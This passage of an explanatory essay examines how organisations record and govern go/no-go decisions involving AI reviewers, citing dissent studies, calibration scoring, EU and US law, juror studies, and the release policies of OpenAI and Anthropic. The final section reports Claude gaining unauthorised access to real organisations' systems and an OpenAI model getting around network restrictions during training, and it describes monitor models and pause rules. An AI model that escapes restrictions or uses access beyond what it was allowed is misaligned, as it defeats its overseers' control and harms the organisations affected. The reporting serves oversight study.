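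Written dissent also leaves a record that people outside the agency can request. On 18 September 2026, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the NRC's chairman for staff non-concurrences and the justification for each significant change to the agency's rules.

### An AI that relays a junior colleague's view

Organizations may want to use an AI reviewer to raise objections that employees are afraid to raise themselves in case it hurts their chances of promotion. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this with 96 people in 24 groups.

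The researchers randomly assigned three people in each group to be "seniors" and one to be the "junior". The groups discussed imaginary business decisions in an online chat, such as whom to promote to team leader. The instructions pushed seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one. Juniors also believed that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, though everyone received the same amount.

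Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, a language model posted its own counterarguments to the majority's view. In the other half, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know this was possible, so they couldn't tell when they were answering a colleague.

An earlier draft, *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, gives the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

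| Juniors' rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Sidelined by the group | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The counterarguments made juniors feel less sidelined and more satisfied, but did not make them feel safer. One junior said that with the AI disagreeing too, they no longer felt like the only one who stood out. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) also reports higher satisfaction in 12 groups with the same study design, although these may be some of the same groups.

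Having the AI relay the juniors' views backfired. The juniors expected their opinions to count for more when they came from the AI, but watched the seniors dismiss them. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The seniors in this experiment didn't know the opinions were the juniors', so they didn't have to answer them as they would a colleague who spoke up in person.

Lee and colleagues conclude that relaying increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors sent about as many messages as before. They typed around 23% more characters than without AI, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

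Neither method seems to have changed many decisions. Across the experiment, groups chose the seniors' preferred option 80% of the time. That isn't necessarily bad, since the tasks had no right answer and the seniors may have had the better case. The experiment was also small, with only twelve juniors in each AI condition, and a twenty-minute discussion between strangers doesn't closely resemble one in a hospital, where people will work together for years.

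The seniors' behaviour still somewhat supports the worry that a team with a stake in its plan will dismiss an AI's objections too easily. They already had a preference, and they had an excuse to ignore the objection because it came from a machine.

The hospital shouldn't try to protect a nurse by putting her worry in the AI reviewer's report. It would do better to record that a member of staff raised the objection and keep the name with the safety committee, as Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest. The officer would then know that an experienced person was worried. This won't always hide the nurse's identity, because people in a small group can often tell who holds an unusual opinion.

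### How likely, and how well founded

A record can also include how sure people were. The US Director of National Intelligence sets writing standards for intelligence analysts in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203, 2015). The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen, and analysts express it in set phrases, such as "unlikely" for 20% to 45% and "very likely" for 80% to 95%. Confidence applies to the judgement itself. Analysts grade it as high, moderate or low, depending on how good their sources are and how well they understand the subject.

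ICD 203 forbids analysts to state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. A hurried minister may read "low confidence that an attack is likely" as meaning that an attack is unlikely, when the analysts may have meant that their few reports all point to an attack.

The hospital needs both the estimate and its basis, because the estimate affects whether to launch and the basis affects whether to check further first. Suppose the AI reviewer gives the room-booking software a 30% chance of a serious flaw. If a flawed launch and a needless delay are equally bad, the threshold for stopping is 50%, so the officer should go ahead if she has to decide at once. If the 30% comes from hundreds of similar launches, she may learn little from another look at this one. If it is a guess from two pages of documentation, a check might change it a lot.

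Suppose the check would reveal either a 5% or an 80% chance of a flaw. The worse result must occur a third of the time for the average to be 30%. She would then stop the launch and expect to lose 0.2*D* instead of 0.8*D*, where *D* is the loss from a needless delay. Saving 0.6*D* a third of the time makes the check worth up to 0.2*D*. If the 30% were so well founded that no check could push it past 50%, checking would be worth nothing. She can use the likelihood to decide whether to go ahead today, and the confidence to help decide whether to find out more first.

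Many AI reviewers report how severe a problem is, rather than how confident they are that it exists. When Copilot marks a comment as "high severity", it is grading how much the problem would matter if it were real. A reader could easily mistake that for a high chance that the problem exists.

### Scoring a stated probability

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far a stated probability was from what happened. Let *f* be the stated chance that a plan will fail, and let *o* be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. The score is

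(*f* − *o*)².

The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the plan fails and 0 if it succeeds. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If a plan succeeds, a reviewer that gave it an 80% chance of failure scores 0.64 (0.8²), while an officer who put the chance at 30% scores 0.09 (0.3²).

One score means little, because plans with a true 80% chance of failure succeed one time in five. Over many plans the scores become informative. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the average score is

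*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The first part comes from luck, which no forecaster can avoid. The second part is zero only when the stated probability equals the true one, so exaggerating and hedging both make the average worse.

In the example of 1,000 plans, 31% of the plans that drew an objection were flawed, as were 2.7% of the others. If the reviewer states these probabilities, its average score is 0.075 (lower is better), compared with 0.09 for giving every plan a 10% chance without reading any of them. If it instead attaches "80%" to every objection, its average rises to 0.138, which is worse than not reading the plans, even though it objects to the same ones. The exaggeration could also change a decision, because an officer who believed the 80% would stop the room-booking software when she should go ahead.

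A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the plans it gives a 30% chance of failure do fail. Language models have often been poorly calibrated. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) asked leading models very hard academic questions and had them state their confidence. The models got most of the answers wrong while usually claiming high confidence. The test overstates the problem, because the researchers kept only questions that leading models had already failed, and newer models answer many more of them correctly. But models may be similarly overconfident about a difficult plan that resembles nothing in their training.

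Models likely guess instead of admitting uncertainty partly because of how developers test them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know", and developers who tune a model to do well on such tests teach it to guess. The Brier score removes this incentive because it penalizes a confident wrong answer more than a doubtful one.

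In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people who read a model's explanations overestimated the accuracy of its answers. Longer explanations raised their trust without improving the answers. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged its accuracy better. This is a good reason to record a numerical confidence level instead of leaving the officer to infer one from the wording.

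These experiments used general questions and models that are now old, so they don't show how far a hospital should trust its own AI reviewer. The hospital could find out by running the tool on a few hundred old plans. If the tool gives some plans an 80% chance of a flaw and 31% of them turn out to be flawed, staff can read its "80%" as "31%". The hospital would have to repeat the test with each new version of the tool, and it would still lack results for the plans it stopped.

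### Explaining the process or defending the result

The officer's own judgement is harder to score, because she makes perhaps ten such decisions a year. The board could instead ask her to explain how she decided. Psychologists have found that this helps only under certain conditions.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) review research on how accountability affects judgement in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. People think most carefully and self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain themselves. It also helps if they don't know what the audience wants to hear, and if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how they reached their judgement. People who already know the audience's view tend to adopt it, and those who have already committed themselves to a position mostly look for arguments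 that they were right.

The hospital's officer starts at a disadvantage because she has been committed to the switch for months and probably knows that the board wants it on time. If she first sees the form on Thursday, after telling everyone to prepare for Friday, she is likely to write a polished defence of going ahead. The board could improve her chances of judging the decision impartially by telling her at the start of the project what she will have to explain, and by not hinting at which answer it prefers.

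Lerner and Tetlock also find that it matters whether people answer for the process or the outcome. In an experiment in *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992), people had put money into a product that then did badly, and had to decide how much more to spend on it. Those who expected to be judged on how they decided added less money than those who expected to be judged on the results. Having to defend a bad result seems to make people more determined to rescue the project. An officer who has booked three hundred extra shifts is in a similar position, which supports the rule Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for reviews.

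Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. People held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their method, and the gap grew over time, but those held accountable for their method were better at sharing useful knowledge.

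The most likely reason for the difference is feedback. The forecasters made many predictions and learned how they turned out, so good scores reflected skill and they could learn from bad ones. The hospital's officer is deciding on only one switch, and its success may be luck, so she should answer mainly for how she decided. The AI reviewer makes enough forecasts to score, so whoever chose it should answer for its results.

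Even a review of the process can make people timid. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. In a hospital with an AI reviewer, the easiest choice to defend will usually be agreeing with the AI. The officer needs to know that the board will accept a well-argued override even if it ends badly, and she will believe this only after she has seen the board accept one.

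### One override, written down

Suppose the hospital's reviewer objects to the missing doses and the officer decides to go ahead anyway. Her record, which she signs at 11:40 on Thursday, might look like this:

| Entry | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Decision and owner | Start the switch on Friday at 18:00. Joan Alvarez, chief operating officer. |
| Evidence | Trial-run log; AI reviewer's report of Wednesday evening; pharmacist's check of all 212 orders. |
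| AI objection | 212 orders arrived without a dose. Do not start until someone explains why. Stated chance of a serious medication failure: 60%. |
| Result of the check | 206 orders belong to dummy patients. Six belong to real patients, and in all six a doctor had typed the dose as free text. |
| Human dissent | A member of the night staff wants another trial run first. The safety committee has the name. |
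| Response | Override. Pharmacists will re-enter every free-text dose by Friday at 16:00, and all wards will keep printed drug charts until Monday. |
| Likelihood of serious failure | 5%. I would hold the plan at 9% or more. |
| Confidence | Moderate. The pharmacist checked every order, but nobody has repeated the trial run. |
| Stopping and undoing | The duty pharmacist can order a return to the old system if more than five real orders lack a dose. This is possible until Saturday at 18:00. |
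| What happened | To be completed after 30 days. |

The 9% threshold comes from the advisory view and assumes that a flawed switch would do ten times as much damage as a needless delay. Her 5% estimate is only slightly below it. A board member who thinks the true figure was 10% should conclude that she ought to have waited. The board member can also see what to ask her, including whether the pharmacists could really re-enter every free-text dose by Friday afternoon and why she went ahead without the second trial run that the night staff wanted.

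If the switch succeeds, her Brier score is 0.0025 and the reviewer's is 0.36. If it fails, hers is 0.90 and the reviewer's is 0.16. One outcome isn't enough to tell who is the better judge, but forty such records from a hospital chain might begin to show it.

The form is most likely to change the decision while she is filling it in. For example, she may reach the entry about returning to the old system and find that nobody knows how long that will remain possible. That would give her a reason to hold the plan that wasn't in the AI reviewer's report.

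## Who answers in law for following or overriding the machine?

If the switch harms a patient, a court may ask the officer the same questions as the board. She knows this on Thursday morning, so she is likely to favour whichever choice would be easier to defend. The legal pressures on her can conflict. European data protection law discourages organisations from following a machine almost automatically, while mock jurors in the United States have been harsher on doctors who overrode one.

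### A power to overrule the machine

The European Union's AI Act contains detailed rules on human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, these include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and systems that form part of regulated products. The rules cover a tool that ranks job applicants but probably not one that checks a hospital's software migration, though the hospital could adopt them voluntarily.

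Under Article 14 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 14*), the provider, the company that supplies a system, must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. The provider must enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when they use the system's recommendations to make decisions.

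The power to override protects people because it rules out software that blocks a plan and can't be overruled. Awareness of automation bias is a much weaker protection. Clinicians in the painkiller trial had to respond to a warning and still prescribed as before, so a notice about the bias is unlikely to achieve much. A regulator could ask for more, since Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". But the article doesn't specify a test of whether they catch the system's errors, which is the evidence Ben Green would demand.

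Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). An organisational chart doesn't prove this, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A deployer would need to show who the reviewer is, what she may decide, what should make her step in, and who she can escalate a case to.

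"Authority" and "support" may be the most useful words in the two articles. A recruiter who has one afternoon to read 300 AI-ranked applications may be competent and trained, but she hardly has the support she needs. Former employees say NaviHealth disciplined staff for departing from the estimates of its tool, nH Predict. An employer that did this would have trouble claiming that it had given its staff authority. Courts have yet to interpret either word, so this reading is only plausible.

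The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by face or another bodily feature. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the second check disproportionate.

High-risk systems must also be able to log events automatically. The European Commission's *Article 12* ties these logs to detecting risks and monitoring how the system works. It expressly requires them to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. A recruitment tool's log could therefore show that the tool rejected an applicant at 18:05 without showing whether anyone read her application. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six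 months.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Until then, people affected by an automated judgement in Europe rely mainly on older law.

### When a score is already the decision

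The most important older law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

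An organisation might hope to avoid all this by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. A credit dispute in Germany tested a version of that argument. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

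The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects a person. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, so the remaining question was whether it significantly affected the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when a consumer's score was too low. The Court of Justice held that when the recipient "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

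Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would have been a gap in OQ's legal protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain its logic because, by its own argument, it hadn't decided anything. The bank might have had to explain the refusal but generally wouldn't have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it, and the Court left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

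An AI objection could count as a decision for the same reason. Suppose a bank buys an AI reviewer that objects to some loan applications, and its staff refuse 97% of those applicants. The objection is then probably the decision, even if an employee signs every refusal. It wouldn't help the bank to show that staff use their own judgement when the tool raises no objection, because the Court relied on what happened after a low score. The tool would need a legal basis for making decisions, even though the vendor may believe that it sells advice.

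The ruling has limits. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. With different facts, a score could be ordinary advice, and the Court gave no percentage at which advice becomes a decision. The argument about a gap is weaker when an organisation runs its own tool, because the organisation can explain both the score and the refusal. Article 22 protects people from decisions about them, so it would cover a job application but not the hospital's switch of record systems.

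Staff may also agree with the tool 97% of the time because it is excellent and they have checked every objection and found most of them sound. Since the Court looked at the score's influence on the outcome, it isn't clear how much careful checking would help the bank. Telling staff to override the tool more often could easily make the bank's decisions worse, as overrides did for most of the bail judges. It would be safer to give staff relevant facts that the tool lacks, such as a new job that isn't yet in the applicant's credit file, and to record when those facts changed the result.

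Article 22 may change, though SCHUFA remains the law for now. The European Commission proposed that the article no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected. The member states then dropped the proposal from a draft compromise, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. They agreed a negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, but the European Parliament still had to adopt its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

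### Who may refuse a treatment

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but some states have narrower rules for health insurance. An insurer often decides whether an expensive treatment is medically necessary before paying for it. This is a go/no-go decision about a doctor's plan, and an AI reviewer's objection can lead the insurer to refuse payment.

California's SB 1120, passed in 2024, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The tool may not rely solely on data about a group of patients, which would be a problem for software that only estimates how long similar patients usually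 need care.

Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review any refusal on grounds of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include an AI.

Both laws require more of an insurer that follows the machine's objection than of one that ignores it. An insurer can approve a treatment without a doctor's review, but it needs one to refuse. A system that demands a written reason only for overrides does the reverse. The extra step for refusals makes sense here because a wrongful refusal can leave a patient without care she needs. It also gives patients someone to question, a doctor who, unlike software, can lose her licence.

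Neither law guarantees that the doctor spends enough time on each case. Suppose an AI recommends 10,000 refusals a month. Reviewing them at one minute each takes 167 hours, about a month's work for one doctor, while ten minutes each would require ten doctors. The insurer has an obvious reason to prefer one-minute reviews, and a doctor who opens the file, glances at the history and signs could claim to have considered everything on California's list. The word "solely" in Arizona's law allows a similar claim, because a doctor who looked at one line of the patient's notes has arguably relied on something besides the AI.

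A statutory minimum review time wouldn't ensure careful review, because a doctor can leave a file open without reading it, and some refusals are simple enough to need less time. Regulators would learn more by comparing review times with results. If one doctor takes forty seconds per case and never disagrees with the tool, regulators could have independent doctors re-examine fifty of her refusals. They could also plant a few clearly wrong recommendations to see whether she catches them, much as the hospital could test its own managers.

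### What jurors blame doctors for

In malpractice cases, a court usually asks whether a doctor met her duty of care to the patient. In 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published a randomised study of how AI affects that judgment. They recruited 1,334 US adults as mock jurors, who read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, the jurors answered one yes-or-no question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

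The researchers varied what the mock jurors learned about AI. In the brain bleed scenario, these shares sided with the patient:

| What the mock jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50% |
| The AI also found nothing, and how often such results are wrong | 34% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 73% |
| The AI flagged the bleed, and how often such flags are wrong | 49% |

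Mock jurors were much more likely to blame a radiologist for missing a bleed if the AI had caught it, even though her mistake was the same in every version of the case. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The penalty also appeared in a lung cancer scenario.

Telling the mock jurors about the AI's errors removed most of the penalty. A flag is less damning once jurors know that many flags are false and that acting on all of them would send many healthy people for further tests. The hospital's officer could make the same argument, because 69% of the objections in the worked example are false. But she can do so only if someone has measured the tool's error rate, which is another reason to measure it. A high error rate wouldn't excuse her, though, if a pharmacist could have settled the matter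 in ten minutes and nobody asked him.

The penalty creates an incentive to defer to the AI. A radiologist who overrides a flag and is wrong is more likely to lose in court than if she had never used AI. If she follows a false flag, the patient may have a needless scan, which is less likely to end in a lawsuit. The study didn't test false flags, since every radiologist in it had missed a real abnormality.

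Even a modest penalty can change a decision. Suppose the hospital plans new software for appointment reminders, and a flawed launch would do as much damage as a needless delay, so *L* = *D*. The officer should go ahead despite an objection with a 31% chance of being right. But a patient who misses an appointment might sue, and losing the case might cost the officer personally as much as 2*D*. If *q* is her chance of losing after a flawed launch, she will stop the plan when

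*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L* + 2*qD*).

At the 56% rate of blame without AI, the threshold is 32%, and she still goes ahead. At 73%, the threshold falls to 29%, and she stops a plan that she should have launched. If jurors would learn the tool's error rate, *q* is 49% and the threshold rises to 34%, so she goes ahead. The margins are narrow and the rates come from a different profession, but an officer with many routine plans will have some that are this close to the threshold.

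The order in which a doctor works can also affect whether jurors find fault. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist saw none. When she read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% said she had failed in her duty of care. When she read it both before and after, 53% said so. She missed the bleed both times, but reading the scan twice showed the mock jurors that she had formed her own view and then taken the AI seriously.

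This gives doctors a legal reason to form an opinion before seeing the AI's, and doing so may be worth the extra time for a brain scan. The hospital's officer is already committed to her plan, so a first opinion from an outsider would be better evidence of an independent review.

### Following bad advice is a partial defence

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), an earlier experiment, also found that accepting an AI's advice lowered a doctor's perceived liability. The 2,000 US adults who took part judged a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Giving standard care also lowered perceived liability.

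A doctor can have both protections only when the AI recommends standard care. If it recommends something unusual, she loses the protection of standard care by following the advice, or the protection of agreeing with the AI by rejecting it. In the experiment, accepting the advice still helped her, all else being equal. But this doesn't show that she can safely follow any AI recommendation, because patients and their lawyers will also point out that she departed from what other doctors do.

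Bernstein's own study gives the clearest evidence against relying on the AI as an excuse. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half the mock jurors still sided with the patient, only 6 percentage points fewer than without AI. With roughly 130 people in each condition, that gap could easily be chance. So a false "nothing found" from the machine gave the radiologist little or no protection unless the mock jurors also learned how rarely such results are wrong. The incentive is therefore lopsided, because overriding a correct objection adds to the blame, while agreeing with a mistaken clean report hardly reduces it.

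These results are partly good news for the hospital, because an officer who understood them would be wary of ignoring an objection and wouldn't treat a clean report as a defence. But she would still stop too many routine plans, and she might avoid buying an AI reviewer at all, since without one there would be no overridden objection to show a jury.

Some radiologists worry about their legal position when they override an AI, though most of those surveyed in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* did not report this concern. Of the 65 radiologists, 21 did. Twenty said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, and only four said they looked less carefully after the AI had found nothing. These are self-reports from a small group, and people who check less carefully may not notice it. Radiologists who worry about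 their legal position may also still override the tool whenever they think it is wrong.

Unlike a real court, the mock jurors read only a short description, heard no expert witnesses and didn't discuss the case. In many countries, judges rather than lay juries decide malpractice cases, and they rely on court-appointed experts. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question in more than one country. An expert who knows how often doctors disagree with such tools might give a flag less weight than a lay juror would. But an expert might also know that the tool usually outperforms the average radiologist, and judge the doctor more harshly.

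### Can a court review what nobody recorded?

US federal agencies' own inventory now lists more than 3,600 uses of AI. When someone challenges an agency's decision, the court usually reviews it on the record that the agency compiled, and tries not to question officials about their private reasoning. If an agency cancelled a grant because of an AI tool's objection and the record doesn't mention the tool, the court may be reviewing reasons that had little to do with the outcome.

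Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes extending the record. An agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system it used in an official action, covering the system's purpose, version, testing and monitoring. An update that in effect changed the rule the system applies would require a new public procedure. Courts would give weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its tools against set standards, which Caputo calls "deference to audit".

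He separates the reasons for a decision from the question of who is responsible for it, and an outsider needs to understand both. The government's original record in the grants case supplied neither.

Courts can sometimes manage without such a dossier. Judge McMahon ruled on the grants without one, partly because DOGE had no authority over them. A court can also strike down a decision because the stated reasons are bad, without asking who or what wrote them. Doing without a dossier works when the fault is visible in the result or in the law, but fails when the reasons look sensible and the official never considered them. A language model can produce sensible-looking reasons for almost any decision.

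More paperwork also takes time and labor, as Caputo stresses. He describes an agency that took three years to change a single number in an air quality standard, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page explanation. He answers that an agency can reuse one evaluation of a tool across many decisions, so the work grows more slowly than the number of cases. That is persuasive for a system that screens thousands of similar claims, but less so for a tool that an official uses once.

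A good audit result reveals little about how someone used the tool. Even if ChatGPT had passed a test on summarising grant applications, Fox would still have asked it whether a grant related "at all" to DEI. To judge that use, a court needs the question, the answer, the material the tool was given, and the name of the official who read the answer before acting. A dossier can't supply these unless the agency also keeps records of individual cases.

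Agencies might object that this would expose their internal deliberations. An official who tries out arguments on a colleague doesn't normally have to file the conversation, and perhaps the same should apply when she uses a machine. This has some force, because people who expect every question to end up in court may stop asking useful ones. A sensible rule would follow the SCHUFA judgment and include the exchange in the record if the official copied the tool's answer into her reasons, or if officials nearly always follow the tool's objections. If she used it to generate ideas and then did her own work, the exchange can stay out.

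Even an organisation that wants to keep a full record may be unable to. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, explains that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the documents it retrieved or the settings. Several suppliers may each hold part of this information, and a hosted model can change between the decision and the lawsuit. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, who worked with an Italian bank, describe the same problem with hiring tools in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model must comply with the AI Act but may not get the technical information it needs to do so. The employer that uses the tool knows even less and may struggle to oversee it.

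An employer or hospital has the most influence over record-keeping before it buys the tool, when it can insist that the supplier record the model version and settings for every output. It should also ask how long the supplier keeps these records. In the SCHUFA case, OQ complained to the German regulator in October 2018, the regulator rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023. If SCHUFA had kept its logs for only six months, the minimum under the AI Act, it would have deleted them more than a year before the regulator replied.

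## Who decides at AI companies when models help to review a release?

A company that develops frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, can use its existing models to help review the next one, whereas the hospital buys its AI reviewer from a vendor. The company's go/no-go decisions are whether to start or continue a training run and whether to release the resulting model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the competing Claude models, have published rules about who makes these decisions.

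### OpenAI: the chief executive has the final say

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm from three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Staff test a model and compile the results in a report. A Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has reached the High capability level or the more dangerous Critical level. If it has, the group judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can ask for more tests, or it can recommend release, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards.

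The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the "go/no-go decisions" and accepts any remaining risk. That person can also decide without the group's advice, so the group can't block a release by withholding it. OpenAI's Board can reverse a decision, and its safety and security committee can review decisions and demand information.

This is close to the advisory view, and on paper one person answers for each release. But the company's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and picks its chair. A member who opposes a profitable release may wonder whether she will be reappointed. NASA's separately funded Technical Authorities are better protected.

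OpenAI has also put its safety department under Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report from July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said safety engineers would now have a say in launch decisions much earlier. That would help, since objections are easier to deal with early. But Glaese is also responsible for research, and she may find it harder to delay a model that her own researchers built.

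In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the document before it had one. On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way. By then OpenAI had concluded that a model called Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. The 2025 text still appears to be the published version.

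OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before employees can use it for practical work, and another before public release. But OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This could mean that only minor decisions can skip the group, or that important ones can too.

### Anthropic: two people decide

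Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, requires a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The two decision-makers then judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide what to develop or release. The joint wording suggests that either could block a release, but the policy has no rule for a disagreement.

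They normally approve the report before informing the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of the directors. But if a decision depends heavily on comparison with competitors, the Board and the Trust must approve the report themselves. For example, Anthropic might argue that a dangerous model adds little risk because rivals already sell similar ones. The extra check is sensible because a company under commercial pressure could use that argument for almost any release.

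OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts who draft the Risk Report |
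| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule them | The Board | The Board and the Trust, if the case depends heavily on competitors |

The policy gives Anthropic's directors no ordinary power to reverse a release, though they presumably have other ways to stop one, such as replacing the chief executive.

Under Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. An objection is therefore less likely to go no further than one manager, as happened with the warning about the Challenger's seals. These employees still can't stop a release, and the officer whose decision they may be questioning also interprets the policy, so at least one Board member must be able to receive complaints about the officer.

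### What the models contribute

AI companies have more evidence than people can read. After OpenAI disclosed a serious incident in July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the company eventually found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. One person spending five minutes on each transcript would need about six working years.

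Companies use models to review what other models did. At OpenAI, reviewer models examine a model's reasoning and its use of tools, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Investigative agents can then read a full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene. If an agent decides that nobody does, it has settled the case itself. OpenAI could estimate how often agents wrongly dismiss cases by having people read a random sample of the dismissed ones.

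Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the rule for when the system raises an alarm about a likely breach of critical security boundaries. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. The rule suits a training run because a false alarm wastes money but doesn't leave a patient without a drug.

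On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours after the alarm, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the 30-minute rule covered this run, staff apparently took far longer than it allows, unless they had paused the risky part earlier.

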